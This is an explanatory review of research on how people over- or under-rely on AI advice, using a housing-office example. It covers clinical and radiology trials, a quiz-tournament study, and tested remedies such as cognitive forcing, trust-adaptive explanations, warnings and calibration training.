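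The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average. Health workers followed about a third of them, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to choose those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Their follow curve was therefore nearly flat, if agreement with the doctor is a fair measure of good advice. Yet they reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in 0.5%.

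Doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. For 59 patients, chosen partly because the doctors' ratings were unusual, academic physicians also judged the plans from written notes. They found that the model's advice reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points, while the doctors who had examined the same patients found a reduction of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic physicians had more training and may have recognised risks that the others missed, but they may also have been more impressed by well-written plans. At the housing office, a panel that reads only the file could miss facts the caseworker didn't ask about.

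Errors in the evidence ratings cause a different problem, because they make caseworkers seem less responsive to the evidence than they are. Software records the displayed score exactly, but people have to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose half the files have strong evidence and raters put 20% of each kind in the wrong group. A true difference of 50 percentage points in the follow rate will then look like 30, because a fifth of each group belongs in the other. Researchers who analyze ordinary logs may therefore conclude that caseworkers ignore the evidence when in fact raters misjudged its strength. The four-cell trial has less of this problem, since the researchers create the weak version themselves.

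The difficulty of a file can also hide that a caseworker is following the evidence. Files with weak evidence are often hard for her too, so she is less sure of her own answer and more willing to accept someone else's. She may therefore follow weak advice as often as strong advice, even though she discounts it. Comparing files on which she was equally sure before seeing the advice reduces this problem, as does using two versions of the same file.

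### Rare errors and seeded cases

If the assistant is wrong on 2% of files, 1,000 files will contain about 20 errors. Over-reliance can appear only on those where the caseworker's first answer was right. Suppose there are 15 of these and she follows the wrong advice on six. Her observed over-reliance rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 68%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 points either way would take roughly 6,000 files.

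Harm to applicants or patients may be just as hard to measure. A later randomised trial of Penda's tool included more than 9,600 patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. ReachMD puts treatment failure within 14 days at 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest improvement in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

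An office can learn more by adding seeded cases. These are test files with known answers, and some include deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly.

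| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Twelve errors in 40 cases make over-reliance easy to measure, but an assistant that was wrong that often in real use might soon lose its users' trust. Even a lower rate of seeded errors can change the conditions the office wants to study. If the office adds 80 wrong recommendations to 1,000 ordinary files with 20 errors, the error rate rises from 2% to over 9%. Caseworkers who notice may become more careful with every file. The office could spread the test files over several months, but it would then wait longer for an answer.

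Seeded cases also have ethical limits. A test file must never lead to a decision about a real applicant, so the office should use invented or closed files and keep them out of the payment system. Test files also take time from people waiting for help, and at 15 minutes each, 80 of them take 20 hours. The office should tell caseworkers that it uses test files, though not necessarily which ones, and give them some assurance about how managers will use the results. If managers punish people for missing planted errors, caseworkers may look for traps instead of reading files normally.

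Displaying false scores on live files would be harder to justify, because an applicant could lose her home. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of such errors would not be ethically feasible. The Nigerian study shows one way to work with real people. Health workers drafted plans but did not treat anyone, and a doctor who had not seen the model's advice cared for each patient. This protected patients but required a second consultation, and health workers who knew that their plans would have no effect may have taken less care over them. Shadow mode costs less and exposes nobody to wrong advice, so it can't measure how people respond to it.

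### Delegation and adoption in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded almost everything in the case record except independent ratings of the evidence. Teams of experienced players chose AI agents as teammates and played quiz matches against each other. Over 24 matches, 23 people worked with 16 agents and made two kinds of decision about them. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team without anyone checking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team could mute the agent for the rest of the game, which gave 387 decisions about delegation. On other questions, the team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer, which gave 1,440 decisions about adoption.

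Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's were right 59.4% of the time. After they worked together, the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, and failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9% of the cases where they were initially wrong.

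The 1.7% is low partly because its denominator includes questions on which both agents were right and so could not have misled anyone. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time, far above the overall 3.9%. Such cases must have been rare, since even if they accounted for every missed opportunity, they would make up only about 6% of the total. They could be much more common in an office where the assistant often gives the same wrong answers as the caseworkers.

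The players mostly did not follow the displayed confidence, and they were right not to, because choosing by confidence did little better than chance when people and agents disagreed. One researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams cited when they revised an answer. Teams relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on confidence scores in only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' knowledge.

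Players paid some attention to the evidence too. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players were partly responding to what looked like evidence, since they also favoured explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, even though features such as coherent reasoning were better signs that an answer was right.

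Teams improved with practice. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. They were less skilled at deciding when to let an agent act alone. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, achieving 79% of the gain possible with perfect hindsight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost points.

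Gor and colleagues caution that their study can't establish what caused these decisions, because agents with high confidence may also have written better explanations or answered easier questions. The researchers did not vary scores and evidence independently, as a four-cell trial would. The players were unusually motivated experts and learned results quickly. Teams had nobody more knowledgeable to ask, so the tournament provides no evidence about escalation.

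## What has been tested to bring reliance closer to reliability

If the housing office finds that its caseworkers follow weak recommendations as readily as strong ones, it could try pauses, explanations, warnings or training, all of which researchers have tested. Any of these can change how much advice people follow without making them better at choosing which advice to follow.

Suppose a caseworker disagrees with the assistant on 100 files, and the assistant is right on 60 of them. She follows 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, so she gets 42 + 20 = 62 files right. After a general warning about AI errors, she follows 50% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and gets 30 + 28 = 58 files right. She accepts fewer wrong recommendations only because she accepts fewer of every kind. An explanation that led her to follow 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of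 the wrong ones would get 48 + 24 = 72 files right. The gap between the two percentages measures how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It stays at 20 points after the warning and rises to 40 with the explanation.

Many experiments don't allow this comparison. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to calibrate trust and concluded that researchers often measure calibration in ways that limit what they can learn about an intervention's effects.

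### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes a person stop and think before she can accept advice. She may have to answer first, wait, or respond to questions about the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

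Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, the inclination to take on demanding thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier evidence that people high in this trait benefit more from forcing and make better decisions with AI, so the people who most need forcing may benefit least from it.

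Some studies even found that forcing made automation bias worse, according to *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models. Similarly, *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that in some experiments, answering first raised accuracy only because people followed more advice, whether it was right or wrong. This makes sense because writing down an answer gives a person no new information about the advice. For example, a caseworker who has recorded "grant" still doesn't know that the rule the assistant found has been repealed.

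Ghosh and colleagues tested questions that direct attention to the AI's reasoning. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's drafts along with its plan for the writing task. Before judging whether a draft was ready, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

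The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Combining both sets of questions seemed ineffective or even harmful. Users considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company choosing between the designs by satisfaction survey might have picked the weaker one. Over-reliance could also fall because users become more suspicious of every draft, so a reduction is only limited evidence that they make better choices.

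### Responding to the operator's current trust

Forcing usually treats everyone alike, but a caseworker who already doubts the assistant may not need another reason to hesitate. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested help that varies with a person's current trust in the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Participants answered each of 30 questions twice, before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

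Before testing any help, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether these ratings predicted how people responded to the next recommendation. When doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. For both laypeople and doctors, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

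Srinivasan and Thomason also added together the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. The total fell for both kinds of explanation, so people better judged when to follow advice, rather than simply following it more or less often. The table shows results from a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 laypeople. All the figures come from questions on which the person and the model disagreed.

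| | No added help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total of both error rates at moments of low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers right at those moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between following right advice and following wrong advice is 100% minus the total, so it grew from about 17 points to 32.

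Showing the same kind of explanation on every question worked less well. For example, doctors' final decisions were less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop trusting explanations altogether.

They also tested delays with laypeople. When trust was high, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning, had little effect.

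Some of the explanations' effect may also have come from a delay, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The comparison at moments of low or high trust is also weaker evidence than a randomised experiment usually provides. Researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the help could change their later trust, so people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in the other. With counter-explanations, the improvement was smaller across all disagreements than at moments of high trust.

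Fifteen seconds on each of the caseworker's forty files would add ten minutes to her day. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs a trust rating after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's record and the participant's own, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. Their participants also learned every outcome immediately, which a caseworker doesn't. They acknowledge, too, that high trust may be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the person.

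### Matching explanations to the task

The content of an explanation may matter as much as its timing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on two tasks. One hundred people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern, and 80 answered logic questions from the LSAT. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions.

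| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
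| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT, the language model's explanations led people to agree with it more when it was right and correct it more when it was wrong, compared with seeing only its answer. People who saw the explanations were the only LSAT group to score higher than the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

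People working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and people given any form of help did much better. But nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. The probabilities seemed to help people catch more errors than the explanations did, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

A likely reason for the contrast is that some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the text of an LSAT question, but checking a description of rotating shapes may be as hard as solving the puzzle. In the housing office, an explanation that quotes the rule and points to the line on the pay slip would be quick to check, unlike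 a paragraph on why a sofa is "suitable accommodation".

An explanation that people can't easily check may still make them more confident. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

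The LSAT result needs repeating with more people. The paper also reports the same test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, which suggests a copying mistake. The difference in accuracy is large, though.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had used the probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. It would accept the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy on the puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%, so the participants had left much of the information in the probabilities unused. The estimate may be too high, because the researchers calculated it afterwards from the same responses.

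### Warnings, transparency and feedback on trust

Telling people about a system's weaknesses takes less work than redesigning its explanations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this approach with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 predictions by a model that checks photographs for skin cancer. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and others saw high-confidence examples, low-confidence examples or both. The last group saw both kinds and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of a photograph could greatly alter the model's output.

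The researchers compared people's trust in each prediction with six measures of the model's performance. On three of the six, the group warned about the weakness differed significantly in calibration from the group that saw no examples. Its trust did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning, so the warning itself may have added little. The warning also had no reliable effect on people's general trust in the system.

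The set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introduction they received. The researchers conclude that experience matters more than prior information, but this may overstate the effect of experience. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. Calibration was measured as the distance between trust and accuracy, and accuracy differed between sets, so that distance would vary even if everyone reported 70% trust regardless of what they saw.

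Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. They also made no diagnoses of their own, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed what they did.

Another approach is to alert people when their trust is inappropriate. In the experiment in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. Those whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The experiment also varied transparency, or how much the display revealed about the automation.

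The messages did not make people's use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefits of transparency. Greater transparency did improve accuracy and decision times, lower people's perceived workload, and make the system seem more usable. It also raised trust, so if most of the advice was right, some of the gain in accuracy could have come from people accepting more advice in general.

The failed messages and Srinivasan and Thomason's successful pause were both meant to slow people down. One difference is that people could ignore the messages but not the pause. The messages were also general reminders to check that didn't specify what to look for. A caseworker may learn less from reading "please review this file carefully" for the fortieth time than from seeing the date of the pay slip beside the recommendation.

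### Training people's confidence in themselves

A caseworker who overrates her own judgement will reject advice she should follow. Cau and Spano tried to correct this with training. In their second experiment, 159 people guessed whether individuals earned more than $50,000. After each of the first 20 guesses, they learned whether they were right and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then saw a report comparing their average confidence with their accuracy.

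For another 20 questions, one group worked alone and another answered before seeing an AI's advice. A third group got help in a form that depended on their results in training. Most of them had been more confident than the AI but no more accurate, so they saw its advice immediately when the AI was confident and otherwise only after giving their own first answer.

| Group | Accuracy in training | Accuracy afterwards | Calibration error in training | Calibration error afterwards |
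|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Answered before seeing advice | 62.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Help based on training results | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The training had no visible lasting effect on people who then worked alone, although everyone received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The groups with AI improved, but mostly by copying it. Among overconfident participants, those who answered first ended up agreeing with 89% of the AI's right answers and 86% of its wrong ones. Those given help based on training results agreed with 82% and 76%. In both groups, agreement with the AI depended very little on whether it was right.

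Calibration improved for a similar reason. In the group that answered first, the calibration error fell from 0.16 before people saw the advice to 0.09 afterwards. Cau and Spano attribute the improvement largely to people adopting the AI's confidence along with its answers.

Tailoring help to each person also requires measuring their calibration more precisely than 20 questions allow. Cau and Spano counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. Over 20 questions, someone whose true accuracy and average confidence were both 62% would fall outside that range about 65% of the time by chance. Individual labels are therefore unreliable, but chance doesn't explain why so many participants were overconfident, since it would produce about as much underconfidence.

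Neither form of help significantly affected how satisfied participants were or how demanding they found the task. Both also did little to help them recognise wrong advice.

### Doctors and online volunteers

Only Srinivasan and Thomason tested one of these methods, explanations adapted to trust, on both laypeople and professionals. Their supporting explanations and counter-explanations helped doctors as well as laypeople, both separately and together. But each group had only 20 doctors, who diagnosed synthetic patients for small payments on a recruitment website. The researchers excluded people whose unaided accuracy was close to chance, in case they had lied about being doctors. They tested the compulsory pause and the real language model only on laypeople.

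The results on disclosed limitations and self-confidence training come from online volunteers. Cohen and colleagues' puzzles and LSAT questions are not job tasks, so they can't show how professionals would use explanations in their own field. Ghosh and colleagues' writing tasks are closer to ordinary office work.

Other trials with clinicians have tested different kinds of help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to conditions in which they assessed six written cases with a language model. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the help was a reminder of the model's usual accuracy and a colour showing its confidence on each case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning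 and colleagues studied ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI on diagnoses.

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study always had to choose a diagnosis and could not refer a doubtful case to a colleague. The study therefore could not test whether adapting explanations to a user's trust would help a caseworker decide when to escalate.
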